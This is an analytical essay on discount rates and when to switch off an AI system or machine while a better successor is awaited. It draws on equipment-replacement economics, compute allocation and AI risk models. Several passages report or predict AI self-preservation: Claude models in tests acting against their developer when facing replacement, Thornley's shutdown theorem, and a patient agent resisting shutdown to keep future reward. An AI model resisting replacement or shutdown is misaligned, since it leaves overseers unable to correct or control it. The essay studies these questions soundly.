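# Discount rates and the decision to switch off an agent when a better successor is expected

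## The decision and the terms needed to state it

Anyone who runs a machine, a computer program or an AI model and expects a better one has to decide when to switch off the current one. This decision comes up often with AI models. *Model deprecations*, the AI developer Anthropic's running list of retirements, shows eight Claude models retiring between January and November 2026. The next model on the list to retire is Claude Opus 4.5, on 22 January 2027. Its recommended replacement, Claude Opus 5.5, is already available, so customers can test it and switch without a gap in service.

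The decision is harder when the replacement is expected but not yet available. Suppose a firm has an assistant (the incumbent) worth v a year after running costs, and expects a more capable one (the successor), worth V a year, to be ready in T years. The firm can run the incumbent until the successor arrives, or switch it off now and go without an assistant for T years. Some people argue for switching it off now, although that seems the worse choice. Whether their arguments succeed depends partly on how much weight the firm (or the assistant itself, if it has goals) gives to value that comes later.

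### Discounting

The discount rate, r, is the yearly percentage by which someone marks down future value. The discount factor, γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that they give to value one year later, so γ = 1/(1 + r), or about 0.952 at a rate of 5%. A patient person has a low r and therefore a γ close to 1. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, describes the discount factor for a future date as the most that it makes sense to give up today in return for one extra unit on that date.

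Present value is what a future amount, or a stream of future amounts, is worth today after discounting. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), written for British officials appraising public projects, uses the yearly method, which divides an amount by 1 + r for each year of waiting. The present value of 100 units due in ten years is therefore 100/(1 + r)^10, or about 90.5 at a rate of 1%, 61.4 at 5% and 24.7 at 15%. If the wait is thirty years, the present values at those rates are 74.2, 23.1 and 1.5. Some authors discount continuously instead, multiplying by e^(−rt). This gives slightly lower figures, such as 60.7 instead of 61.4, but makes no substantive difference.

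A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that some event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The event could be an accident or the successor's arrival. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) takes the formal definition from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. If X is the time of the event, the hazard rate at time t is the limit of P(t ≤ X < t + Δt | t ≤ X)/Δt as Δt shrinks to zero. When the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of reaching time t without the event is e^(−λt). Ten years without the event then don't change its chance of happening in the eleventh.

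### Why anyone discounts

Two people may both discount at 5% for quite different reasons. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of three decades of research, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) insist on separating time preference itself from the other reasons people favour the present.

Pure time preference means caring less about value simply because it comes later. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether anyone is entitled to do this.

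A person with no such preference may still discount later value because they doubt it will ever come. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that in reinforcement learning, the method of training software agents by reward, a constant hazard rate λ is equivalent to a discount factor γ of e^(−λ). An agent with γ = 0.95 therefore weighs later reward as a fully patient agent would if each step carried a 5% chance of being the last. The Stern Review, the 2007 British study of the economics of climate change, discounted future well-being only for this kind of risk. *Social Discount Rates for Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Freeman, Groom and Spackman, 2018) reports the Review's figures as zero for pure time preference and 0.1% a year for the risk that society collapses.

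Another reason to discount is the return available elsewhere. If a safe investment pays 5% a year, 61.4 units put into it today grow to 100 in ten years. A project that asks for 70 units now and pays 100 in ten years is a bad buy at that rate, even for someone who cares about the future as much as the present. Greaves cautions that this shows only that another investment is better. The project might still beat spending the 70 units today. The argument also applies only to benefits the owner can reinvest, such as revenue from an assistant. An hour of help to a patient this afternoon mostly can't be reinvested.

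Official rates tend to combine several considerations. HM Treasury's guidance of February 2026 sets a rate of 3.5%, of which 0.5 percentage points are for pure time preference, 1 is for catastrophic risk and 2 are for a "wealth effect". The wealth effect is that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will benefit them less. It concerns money, so it does not apply when v and V measure well-being directly. HM Treasury also leaves it out for health benefits, which it discounts at 1.5%.

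*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report to the Treasury, found that the one percentage point for catastrophic risk in the discount rate also covers an unstated amount of obsolescence risk. It recommends taking obsolescence out of the rate and counting it in the yearly benefits. This matters to an owner awaiting a successor because the successor's arrival makes the incumbent obsolete. An owner who includes the chance of arrival in r discounts V as well as v, even though arrival ends v and starts V. Danger from the incumbent itself can't be part of a fixed r either, because it changes with the decision to keep or stop the incumbent.

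### The baseline: keep it running, whatever the rate

Suppose that v is positive and that the incumbent does not affect whether the successor arrives, when it arrives or what it is worth. Then the firm should run the incumbent until the successor arrives, whatever the discount rate.

The proof takes a few lines. Count value at the end of each year. With the incumbent running, the firm gets v in each of the first T years and V in every year after that. With the incumbent off, it gets its outside option, which here is nothing, for T years and then the same V. Subtract the second stream from the first and what remains is v in each of the first T years and zero for ever after. The economists Foster and Mitra (2003), in *Ranking investment projects*, point out that the gap between two present values equals the present value of the yearly differences. So V cancels, and the gain from keeping the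 incumbent is

vγ + vγ² + … + vγ^T = v(1 − γ^T)/r.

Every term on the left is positive because v and γ are, so the sum is positive for any r above zero. At r = 0, the sum is vT. More generally, Foster and Mitra state that a stream has the higher present value at all discount rates if it is no lower in any period and higher in at least one.

Some numbers help here. Let the incumbent be worth 10 a year and the successor 100 a year, for ever, starting after five years.

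| Discount rate | Present value of the incumbent's five years | Present value of the successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.5 | 9,515 |
| 5% | 43.3 | 1,567 |
| 15% | 33.5 | 331 |

The middle column shows what the firm loses by switching the agent off at once. The discount rate changes the size of this loss but never its sign. The values in the right-hand column are the same whichever option the firm picks, so the proof does not use them. They are also far larger than those in the middle column, especially at 1%, so even a slight link between the two columns could matter a great deal to a patient owner.

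The result holds for any set of positive weights on the years, so the discount rate need not be constant. HM Treasury's schedule, which falls to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75, leads to the same decision as a flat rate. The firm also doesn't need to know T. Keeping the incumbent is better for each date on which the successor might arrive, so it is also better on average over all the dates. If the successor never arrives, the firm still has its 10 a year. With a constant arrival hazard h and continuous discounting, the incumbent's expected present value is v/(r + h). At a 5% discount rate and a 20% yearly arrival hazard, which means an average wait of five years, that is 10/0.25 = 40. *Spaces for agreement* develops a general theory of this kind for risky investments, covering choices on which people with different attitudes to time and risk would all agree.

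A conclusion that holds at every discount rate is useful because experts disagree about the rate. In *On multiple discount rates*, Chambers and Echenique cite a survey in which more than 2,000 economists named a rate for long-term projects. The mean answer was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. They say that one stream "discounting dominates" another if it is at least as good at every discount factor, and they suggest using this test to rule out options that nobody should choose, however patient. Switching off early is such an option under the baseline's assumptions.

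### Four ways the baseline can fail

The conclusion depends entirely on those assumptions. Foster and Mitra say that year-by-year dominance is unlikely to help with most practical choices. Usually one option is better early and the other later, so the discount rate can determine which is better overall. Four kinds of dependence can invalidate the simple rule of running the incumbent until the successor arrives.

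The incumbent may delay the successor. It takes up staff, money and computing capacity that the successor needs. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes retiring old models as necessary, for now, to make new ones available, because the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in line with their number. If so, keeping the incumbent buys some v now at the price of some V later. (That is evidence about models competing for capacity once they exist. It doesn't show that running one holds up the invention of the next.)

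It may also endanger the successor's value. An accident could damage the firm or the people the successor was meant to serve, or the incumbent could work against its own replacement. The same Anthropic document reports that some Claude models, in tests, took actions their developer did not want when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

Moving to the successor may involve a one-off expense, called a switching cost, such as when customers have to rewrite and retest what they built on the old model. In *The Challenger* (2025), which models the replacement of one machine learning system by another, the owner switches only if the gains over the remaining periods add up to more than the switching cost. Suppose the move costs 300 and brings an extra 90 a year for four years, after which a third system takes over. The gains have a present value of 319 at a discount rate of 5% and 257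 at 15%. An owner who discounts at 5% therefore switches, but a less patient owner who discounts at 15% keeps the incumbent long after the successor arrives.

Finally, the firm may be unable to undo the switch-off, which would leave it without the old agent to go back to if the successor comes late or disappoints. Freeman and Groom advise handling irreversibility through real options methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open, rather than through the discount rate. Retirements vary a good deal in how final they are. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it also kept offering that model to paying subscribers after retiring it in January 2026.

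Delay and danger can justify switching off the agent before the successor arrives, while a switching cost or an irreversible shutdown mostly affects whether to switch it off after the successor has arrived.

### Whose decision it is

An agent with goals of its own may decide differently from its owner, because it may care about what it achieves while running and give no weight to the successor's V. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, an agent prevents its shutdown if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and causes it if it prefers what it expects from being off.

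This leads to four positions on the decision. The first is to keep the incumbent until the successor is available. The second is to switch it off earlier to avoid delay or danger. The third is to design the agent to leave the decision to the human it serves. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) supports this with a model in which a robot can act, switch itself off or defer to a person. A robot unsure of what the person wants has reason to defer, provided the person chooses rationally. The fourth, more a prediction than a recommendation, is that a patient agent with its own goals will resist being replaced. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an agent that faces a chance p of shutdown at each step weighs the next step's reward by γ(1 − p). Resisting shutdown would raise that weight to γ, which matters a lot to an agent with γ near 1 and very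 little to one that hardly looks ahead.

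## The case for keeping the present system until the successor is in hand

For about a century, economists and engineers have studied when to replace working machines, mostly factory equipment. In their models, it is usually best to keep a machine until a better one is ready to replace it, and often for some time after that.

### One machine or a chain of them

In the 1920s J. S. Taylor and Harold Hotelling proposed running each machine for the number of years that makes its product cheapest per unit. Preinreich (1940), in *The Economic Life of Industrial Equipment*, objected that the right lifetime also depends on what follows the machine. His example is a machine that costs about $19.50 and earns $9 a year when new, a rate that falls by 60 cents with each year of age. Its scrap value is $4 and the interest rate is 5%. If nothing will follow it, the owner should run it for 14.7 years, until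 its earnings fall to 20 cents a year, the interest on the $4.

Now suppose that an endless series of identical machines follows it, with room for only one at a time. The owner should then replace each machine after 7.6 years. At that age it still earns about $4.40 a year, but it takes the place of a new one that would earn $9. In general, the owner should replace a machine once its yearly earnings fall to i(S + G), where i is the interest rate, S is the scrap value and G is the present value of the profits from all later machines (about $84 in this example).

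Preinreich's owner retires a useful machine early only because a new one can start work the same day. Without a replacement, the machine should run for almost twice as long. If the interest rate in the example rises from 5% to 15%, the best lifetime in the endless chain increases from 7.6 years to 8.7, because the profits of later machines count for less. For a last machine with no replacement, the effect is reversed but small. The owner scraps it after 14.0 years instead of 14.7, since the scrap money would now earn more elsewhere. An AI model itself has little scrap value, but the chips it runs on can be sold or rented out, so the incumbent's running costs should include what they would fetch.

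Preinreich admitted that nobody can predict how machines not yet invented will perform, and suggested a rough estimate of G for all of them together. In 1949 George Terborgh simplified the problem by assuming that running costs rise at a constant rate as a machine ages and fall at a constant rate with newer models. In *Optimal Equipment Replacement and Scrapping Under Improving Technology* (2010), Bitros, Hritonenko and Yatsenko credit Vernon Smith with extending Preinreich's result in 1961 to replacements that are better than the machines before them.

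The mathematician Richard Bellman gave the decision the form that most later work uses. In *Notes in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1955), he wrote f(t) for the most that an owner can get, from now on, starting with a machine of age t. Each year the owner takes the better of two options:

- Keep: n(t) + γf(t + 1)
- Purchase: s(t) − p + n(0) + γf(1)

n(t) is what a machine of age t earns after upkeep, s(t) is its trade-in value and p is the price of a new one. Under either option, the owner gets this year's income plus the discounted value of next year's position. If technology improves, the equation must include the calendar date as well as the machine's age. This makes it harder to solve, but the owner still chooses between keeping the machine and replacing it.

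Bellman's equation does not include the option of selling the old machine and doing without one until a better model comes out. An owner would want that option only if the machine earned less in a year than the interest on its current sale price plus the resale value it would lose over that year.

### How much a switch has to earn

Suppose now that the successor is available. Moving to it costs K once and brings in an extra g a year for ever. A stream of 1 a year for ever has a present value of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to 1/r, so the extra income is worth g/r today. The firm should switch only if

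g/r > K.

The same condition can be written g > rK, which means the yearly gain must exceed a year's interest on the switching cost. If g is 3 and K is 20, the two sides are equal at a discount rate of 15%. An owner with a lower rate should switch, and an owner with a higher rate should keep the incumbent even though the successor is better and ready to use.

Unlike in the baseline case, the discount rate matters here, because the firm pays the cost now and gets the benefit later. A higher rate therefore strengthens the case for keeping the present system. To justify spending 20, the gain must be more than 0.2 a year at a rate of 1%, and more than 3 a year at 15%.

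The weak point is the assumption that the gain lasts forever. If the successor will itself be out of date in a few years, g/r overstates its value.

### When the firm expects a third generation

Let a third generation arrive at a constant hazard rate λ, and suppose that it is good enough for the firm to adopt it at once, at the same cost whether it is then running the incumbent or the successor. From that date on, the firm's position is the same either way. The successor's extra g therefore lasts only until the third generation arrives. With continuous discounting it is worth g/(r + λ), just as an incumbent awaiting its successor was worth v/(r + h). The firm should adopt the successor only if

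g/(r + λ) > K.

The table shows both tests for g = 3. The right-hand column uses λ = 0.2, an average wait of five years for the third generation. The firm should adopt the successor if the figure exceeds the switching cost of 20.

| Discount rate | Value of the gain if it lasts for ever | Value of the gain with a third generation expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 60 | 12.0 |
| 10% | 30 | 10.0 |
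| 15% | 20 | 8.6 |

No figure in the right-hand column reaches 20. Even at a discount rate of zero, the gain is worth only 3/0.2 = 15, so the firm should skip the successor however patient it is. Expected progress reduces the value of the successor's gain in the same way as a higher discount rate. An owner who discounts at 5% and expects the third generation in five years on average should value the successor's gain as if the discount rate were 25% and no third generation were coming. The owner still discounts the third generation's own benefits at 5%.

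This result depends on the third generation being much better than the successor. Suppose it would earn only 3.2 a year more than the incumbent, against the successor's 3. At a 5% rate, adopting the successor now and keeping it for ever is worth 3/0.05 − 20 = 40. Waiting for the third generation is worth 0.8 × (3.2/0.05 − 20) = 35.2, where 0.8 is the average discount factor for the wait, so the firm should adopt the successor now.

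A firm that skips one generation won't necessarily skip them all, because the incumbent falls further behind with each new generation. If the third generation earns 6 a year more than the incumbent, and the firm expects a fourth at the same hazard rate, adopting the third is worthwhile if 6/(r + 0.2) > 20. The decision again depends on the discount rate, which must be below 10%.

With a constant λ and a fixed K, the choice about the successor is now or never, because nothing changes while the firm waits. But switching costs often fall. Rajagopalan, Singh and Morton (1998), in *Capacity Expansion and Replacement in Growing Markets*, describe a firm with ageing personal computers that has to decide whether to upgrade now or wait for a better product, and whether to buy an innovation at once or wait for its price to fall.

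Suppose that K falls by a fraction δ a year. Delaying the switch for a year then loses g but saves about (r + λ + δ)K: a year's interest on K, the chance that the third generation arrives first and the firm never has to pay for the successor, and the fall in the price. The firm should wait until K has dropped to g/(r + λ + δ) and then switch. With g = 3, a 5% discount rate, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, that threshold is 8.6, which K takes eight and a half years to reach from a starting cost of 20. There is an 18% chance that the third generation still hasn't arrived by then. A firm that discounts at 15% would wait eleven years.

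Mehrez, Rabinowitz and Shemesh (2000), in *A Discrete Maintenance and Replacement Model under Technological Breakthrough Expectations*, studied a similar situation, in which a firm has one machine, can buy a better one now, and expects a third to become available at a random date. In their numerical examples, the firm could raise its profit by delaying the purchase of the better machine, without necessarily forgoing it. The firm could also choose how well to maintain each machine, and the best plan was full maintenance up to some point and none after it.

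*A discounted machine‐replacement model with an expected future technological breakthrough* (Goldstein, Ladany and Mehrez, 1988) is about an owner with an ageing machine when the only machines on sale are no better than the old one was when new. The owner can buy a similar machine now, or run the old one for at least one more period in case the breakthrough comes. The better choice depends on the costs of buying and operating each machine, their resale values and the probability distribution of the breakthrough's date.

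Kusaka and Suzuki (1990), in *Equipment Replacement Behavior under Innovative Technological Advances*, consider an owner who knows when a breakthrough will arrive. The owner should put off replacement if the breakthrough is close and buy another ordinary machine if it is far away. Suppose an ordinary machine costs 20, saves 6 a year and has no resale value once the breakthrough arrives. At a discount rate of 5%, it pays for itself only if the breakthrough is more than 3.6 years away. At 15%, the breakthrough must be more than 4.6 years away, so a less patient owner again keeps the old machine in more cases. Kusaka and Suzuki also assume that ordinary machines become cheaper when the breakthrough arrives, which is another reason to wait.

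### Does faster progress shorten a machine's life?

In the 1980s many people blamed the weakness of American manufacturing on firms that kept old tools too long because they insisted on a quick payback. Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith (2001), in *A Paradox in Equipment Replacement under Technological Improvement*, tested this idea in a model with no final date, so short planning horizons could not affect the answer. They found that even an owner with an unlimited planning horizon should keep machines longer when technology improves faster.

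In their model, all costs fall by a constant factor each period. Call it c, so that c = 0.8 means a fall of 20%. Let C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on be the cost of owning a machine in its first, second and third periods, at today's prices. The cost in period k is then c^(k−1)·C_k, and discounting multiplies it by a further γ^(k−1). The two factors always appear together, so the owner's problem is the same as one with no technical progress and a discount factor of

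α = γc.

If the owner replaces the machine every i periods, the cost of the endless chain of machines is the discounted cost of one machine divided by 1 − α^i. The best lifetime is the i that minimizes this cost. Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith prove that a smaller α never makes the best lifetime shorter, provided that the cost per period first falls with age (if it falls at all) and then rises. This holds whether α is small because the owner is impatient or because costs are falling fast.

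For example, suppose a machine costs 100 to buy and 5 to run in its first year, its running costs rise by 5 each year, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. With no progress, the best lifetime is seven years. If costs fall by 20% a year, it is eight years. If they halve every year, as Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith say memory chip prices do, it is twelve. An owner who expects no progress but has a discount factor of 0.76 would also keep the machine for eight years, since 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

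However, the factor c applies to the running costs of machines already in the factory as well as new ones, so both get cheaper to run at the same rate. Bitros and colleagues instead assume that only new machines benefit from progress, with each year's machines more productive than the last by a rate μ. If the price of new machines rises in step with their productivity, the best lifetime for small μ is approximately √(2C/μ), where C is the price of a machine divided by the yearly revenue from its output. Faster progress therefore shortens the existing machine's life. A machine that costs one year's revenue is best kept for about 14 years when μ is 1% and 7 years when μ is 4%.

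Both assumptions fit AI models to some extent. Cheaper chips cut the cost of running both old and new models, as Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith assume. Better training methods mostly benefit the new model, as Bitros and colleagues assume. Replacement theory therefore does not show that rapid progress is a reason to keep old systems longer. The earlier literature was also divided, as shown by two models by Suresh Nair and Wallace Hopp that Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith cite. In one, a higher chance of a breakthrough makes the owner more likely to keep the present machine, while in the other it can lead the owner to replace it sooner.

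The disagreement may depend partly on whether the owner anticipates technological progress. In *Stochastic Equipment Capital Budgeting with Technological Progress*, Adkins and Paxson work out how far an old machine's revenue must fall, and its operating costs rise, before replacement is justified. They conclude that managers who anticipate progress, or are very unsure how much there will be, should wait longer. This fits the test g/(r + λ) > K, in which expecting a third generation counts against buying the successor.

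The models' results differ less on the effect of patience. The discount rate is absent from the approximation √(2C/μ) but appears in the full equation. If μ is 4%, the machine costs one year's revenue and product prices are constant, the best lifetime is 8.0 years at a 5% discount rate and 9.3 years at 15%. So the less patient owner keeps the machine longer, as in Preinreich's chain and in the model of Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith.

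### Replacing a machine-learning model

*The Challenger* studies a modern version of the problem, in which a lender has a credit-scoring model in use when a new source of data makes a better one possible. The new model has few examples to learn from at first and improves as more loans come in. At each review, the lender can switch to it, discard it for good or keep collecting data. The old model stays in use until the lender switches, and the lender has no option to turn it off early and wait for the new one.

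The basic version of the paper's model has a fixed end date and no discounting. In it, how fast the new model learns largely determines when the lender should stop collecting data, and the costs determine whether switching is worthwhile at all. The paper finds that adding discounting does not change the structure of the results. If both models cost the same to run, switching can be worthwhile only if the new model's long-run gain per period is greater than K(1 − γ)/γ. Since (1 − γ)/γ equals r, this is the rule g > rK again.

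A more patient lender, who discounts the future less, should spend longer improving the new model before switching to it, which may seem to contradict that rule. The paper shows that a discount factor γ has much the same effect as an end date 1/(1 − γ) periods away, which is 20 periods for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The patient lender therefore has more time to benefit from a better model. How much longer it should wait depends on the learning curve. If the new model's remaining shortfall shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, and there is no switching cost, the lender with γ = 0.99 should wait roughly three times as long as the one with γ = 0.95. A less patient lender is therefore less likely to switch at all, but should switch sooner if the switch is worth making.

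In tests on records from Lending Club, an online lending platform, a lower discount factor again moved the best switching point earlier. Across the settings the paper tried, the average best point lay between the fourth and sixth of eight reviews, when the lender had data on about 7,500 to 31,500 loans. These tests compared only two discount factors, and the main tests set the switching cost to zero, so they are better evidence about when to switch than about whether to switch.

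### The assumption that the old machine is harmless

The main objection to applying these models to AI is that they assume the old machine neither delays nor endangers the new one. Bellman assumes immediate delivery. Kusaka and Suzuki fix the date of the breakthrough in advance, and Goldstein and colleagues take its probability distribution as given. This is reasonable for a lathe, because running an old one in one factory doesn't slow the invention of a better one or damage the new one when it arrives. An AI system might slow the development of its successor or damage it.

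A replacement economist can answer part of this objection by counting v as what remains after paying the rental price of the incumbent's chips and the salaries of its engineers. If v is positive and the firm can get more chips and engineers at those prices, the incumbent isn't holding the successor back. This answer fails when the firm can't get more at any price, as may happen with the newest chips or a few expert researchers, because the market price then understates what the successor loses.

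The economist can treat danger similarly, by subtracting the expected harm of each year's operation from v. But if the harm would fall on the successor, its size depends on the discount rate, because the firm would lose the present value of everything the successor would have earned. Two owners who agree on the chance of an accident could therefore disagree about whether v is still positive, and in this case the more patient owner has the stronger reason to switch the incumbent off.

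## The case for switching the present system off early

The main reasons to switch a useful system off early are delay and danger, but scientific computing provides a related argument for holding back that does not depend on discounting.

### Jobs that finish sooner if they start later

In 1999 five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when a researcher with a long calculation should put off buying a computer. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. If a job would take W months on today's machine, a researcher who waits t months before buying one will finish after

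t + W·2^(−t/18) months.

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the run. The total time is smallest if the researcher starts when the job would take 18/ln 2, or about 26, months on the machine then on sale. The researcher should therefore start any shorter job at once and wait 26 × ln(W/26) months before starting a longer one, where W is the number of months the job would take on today's machine. For a 41.2-month job, the best plan is to wait a year and then run it for 26 months, which finishes 3.25 months earlier than starting today. For a 40-month job, the researcher could wait two years and still finish no later than by starting today.

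Faster progress lowers the threshold. In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025), the research group Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to training AI models. It estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 35% more computing power per dollar, a combined yearly gain of about fourfold. At that rate, the longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months. All such figures assume that progress continues. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the waiting rule but warns that Moore's law, the doubling trend behind it, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

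The rule applies when a calculation is worth nothing until it finishes, so waiting gives up no income, and when the researcher can afford only one computer and can't move a half-finished job to a better one. The advice changes if a successor can take over unfinished work. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) suggests that it may be worth starting an ambitious project now, in the hope that more capable agents will soon be able to finish it faster.

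An AI assistant lacks the first feature because it produces value every day, but it may partly share the second if it competes with the successor for resources.

### When the incumbent delays the successor

Suppose that running the incumbent postpones the successor by d years. If the firm switches the incumbent off now, it gets nothing for T years and then V a year for ever. If it keeps the incumbent, it gets v a year for T + d years and V a year after that. With continuous discounting, the incumbent's work is worth v(1 − e^(−r(T+d)))/r today, and the d years of the successor that the firm loses are worth V·e^(−rT)(1 − e^(−rd))/r. The 1/r cancels, so the firm should run the incumbent only if

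v(1 − e^(−r(T+d))) > V·e^(−rT)(1 − e^(−rd)).

Let v = 1, V = 10, T = 5 and d = 1. At a discount rate of 5%, the incumbent's six years are worth 5.2 and the successor's lost year is worth 7.6, so the firm should switch the incumbent off. At 20%, they are worth 3.5 and 3.3, so the firm should keep it. The break-even rate is about 18.5%. A higher rate shrinks the loss more than the gain because the incumbent starts earning today, while the lost year is five years away.

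However, a low discount rate justifies switching off early only if the delay is long enough. With no discounting, the firm compares six years of the incumbent at 1 with one year of the successor at 10. If the delay were only half a year, the comparison would be 5.5 with 5, and the firm would keep the incumbent at that rate and every higher one. Switching off can be justified at some discount rate only if the delay, d, exceeds vT/(V − v), which here is 5/9 of a year, or 6.7 months.

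A model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests how long the delay might be for an AI developer. In Gan's scenario, the developer spends 45% of its computing capacity (compute) on serving customers, 50% on making models more capable and 5% on making them safer. It needs 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. If the developer halves that compute, it finishes 4.1 months late.

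Gan never lets the research share rise above 50%, but by the same formula, a developer that stopped serving customers and moved that compute to capability research would finish the successor in 14.6 months instead of 18. It would get the successor 3.4 months sooner but lose 18 months of the present system's service. With no discounting, the switch is worthwhile only if the successor is worth more than 5.3 times as much per month as the present system. At a discount rate of 5%, the figure is 5.5. When the wait is this short, the discount rate hardly matters, and the decision depends on how much better the successor will be.

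### When the incumbent could destroy the successor's value

Now suppose that the successor arrives after T years either way, but that running the incumbent carries a constant hazard rate h of an accident that ends both v and V for good. The chance of an accident before the successor arrives is 1 − e^(−hT). The firm should run the incumbent only if

v(1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/(r + h) > (1 − e^(−hT))·V·e^(−rT)/r.

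The left side is the expected present value of the incumbent's work, which stops if there is an accident. The right side is the chance of an accident multiplied by the present value of everything the successor would have earned.

If v, V and T stay as before and h is 0.5% a year, the chance of an accident over five years is about 2.5%. At a discount rate of 5%, the incumbent's work is worth 4.4 and the expected loss is 3.8, so the firm should keep the incumbent. At 3%, the figures are 4.6 and 7.1, so the firm should switch it off. The break-even rate is about 4.5%.

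The table gives the shortest delay and the smallest accident hazard that would each alone justify switching off this incumbent.

| Discount rate | Shortest delay | Smallest yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9 months | 0.10% |
| 5% | 7.7 months | 0.57% |
| 10% | 9.0 months | 1.30% |
| 15% | 10.6 months | 2.25% |

As the discount rate approaches zero, the delay needed levels off at 6.7 months, but the hazard needed falls to zero. The incumbent's five years are worth at most 5, while the present value of a successor that works forever grows without limit. A perfectly patient owner should therefore switch off an incumbent that carries any such hazard.

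That conclusion requires the harm to be permanent. If an accident wiped out only the first ten years of the successor's work, an owner with a discount rate of zero would accept any hazard below v/(10V), which is 1% a year. An owner who expects other disasters also has a discount rate above zero. At the 0.1% a year that the Stern Review allowed for the collapse of society, the hazard threshold for permanent harm is about 1 in 10,000 a year.

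To apply the model, an owner needs to know which dangers come from running the incumbent. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates "state hazard", the danger of operating a system of a given capability, from "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a stronger one. State hazard builds up with every month of use, while step hazard depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Only state hazard belongs in h, because switching off the incumbent doesn't make building the successor any safer.

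Gan's scenario uses a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of humans losing control of AI. Gan attributes half of the hazard to operating models, and that half averages 46% a year over the 18 months. Even if the overall chance were 25%, that half would average about 10% a year, well above every threshold in the table. These figures are assumptions about AI that can automate AI research, so they are a poor guide to the hazard from an ordinary assistant. A developer that stopped serving customers would still face the danger from copies it runs internally.

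In one policy that Gan examines, the developer stops serving customers to make the successor safer. It first puts all its compute into safety research, and then develops the successor along the usual path while safety research gets whatever compute is left over. Because compute keeps growing, starting development later leaves plenty for safety research. If that research is just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all the service they would have had in the first two years, but only 13% of the value of the service over five years. Someone who looks only two years ahead would therefore consider the loss much larger than a more patient person would.

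### Delay and risk on the largest scale

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically delay settlement only by years or decades. He therefore concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction or a similar permanent loss by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

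Bostrom allows for some discounting in the argument about delay, but the ten-million-year figure requires almost none. If value flows at a constant rate for ever and the annual discount rate is r, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about 0.01/r years. The limit is ten years at a discount rate of 0.1%, one year at 1% and 2.4 months at 5%. A limit of ten million years requires a rate of about a ten-millionth of one percent. Bostrom also notes that people who care only about those already alive have a reason to hurry, since many of those alive now could die during the delay.

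A short model that Binder published in 2021 shows how long to hold back a dangerous but valuable system while safety work continues. As Bostrom explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance of disaster from other causes. Let b be that hazard and q the chance that a launch today ends in disaster, and suppose that safety work reduces q at a rate s a year. A launch at time t succeeds with probability

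e^(−bt)(1 − q(t)).

This is highest when the launch risk, q, has fallen to b/(b + s). If the background hazard, b, is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls at a rate, s, of 10% a year, the launch should wait until its risk is down to about 1%. If the risk is 20% today, that takes 30 years.

Binder's model has no incumbent, but a dangerous one would add to the background hazard, b. Suppose it raises b from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. The best launch date is then only 12.6 years away, when the launch risk is still 5.7%, and the overall chance of success drops from 96% to 87%. Switching the incumbent off would make it safer to wait for a better successor. Switching it off matters much less to an impatient owner, because discounting has the same effect as extra background hazard. At a discount rate of 5%, the owner should accept a launch risk of up to 34% even without the incumbent, and so should launch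 at once.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long to run a system that is both useful and dangerous. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. Society should run it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, because 10 is the ratio of growth to risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about 6 years of consumption, since it is valued at around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000 per person.

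The value of life rises as people get richer, and it rises faster when the benefit of extra consumption shrinks more quickly. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold with a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, where the benefit shrinks faster, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, already below the threshold of 6, so society should shut the AI down immediately. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate how sensitive the decision is to them.

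The discount rate cancels out of this first model because the extra consumption and the extinction are both permanent. In the risk model above, the incumbent's benefits end when the successor arrives but the harm is permanent, so a low discount rate counts heavily against running the incumbent. A low rate counts less against an incumbent that produces something lasting, such as a new medical treatment, because that is closer to Jones's case.

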